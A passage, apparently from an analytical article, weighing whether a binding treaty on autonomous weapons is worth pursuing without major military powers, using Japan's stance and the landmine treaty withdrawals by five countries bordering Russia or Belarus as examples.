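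States' hesitation is understandable. 日本時事新聞 points out that a binding treaty would restrict Japan if it joined, but would not cover the weapons of North Korea, Russia and China if they stayed out. In 2024 the Japanese government said it was important to include every country with advanced technology and preferred effective rules to binding ones. But a process that includes those countries cannot produce rules they dislike, so waiting for them also has a drawback.

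The landmine treaty gives some support to both views. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet it made landmines disreputable enough that most armies stopped buying them, including some that had not signed. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted the ban when they felt safe. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they decided they needed mines to defend their borders with Russia or Belarus, and by early 2026 all five had left the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would face the same difficulty from the start, at least among Russia's neighbours.
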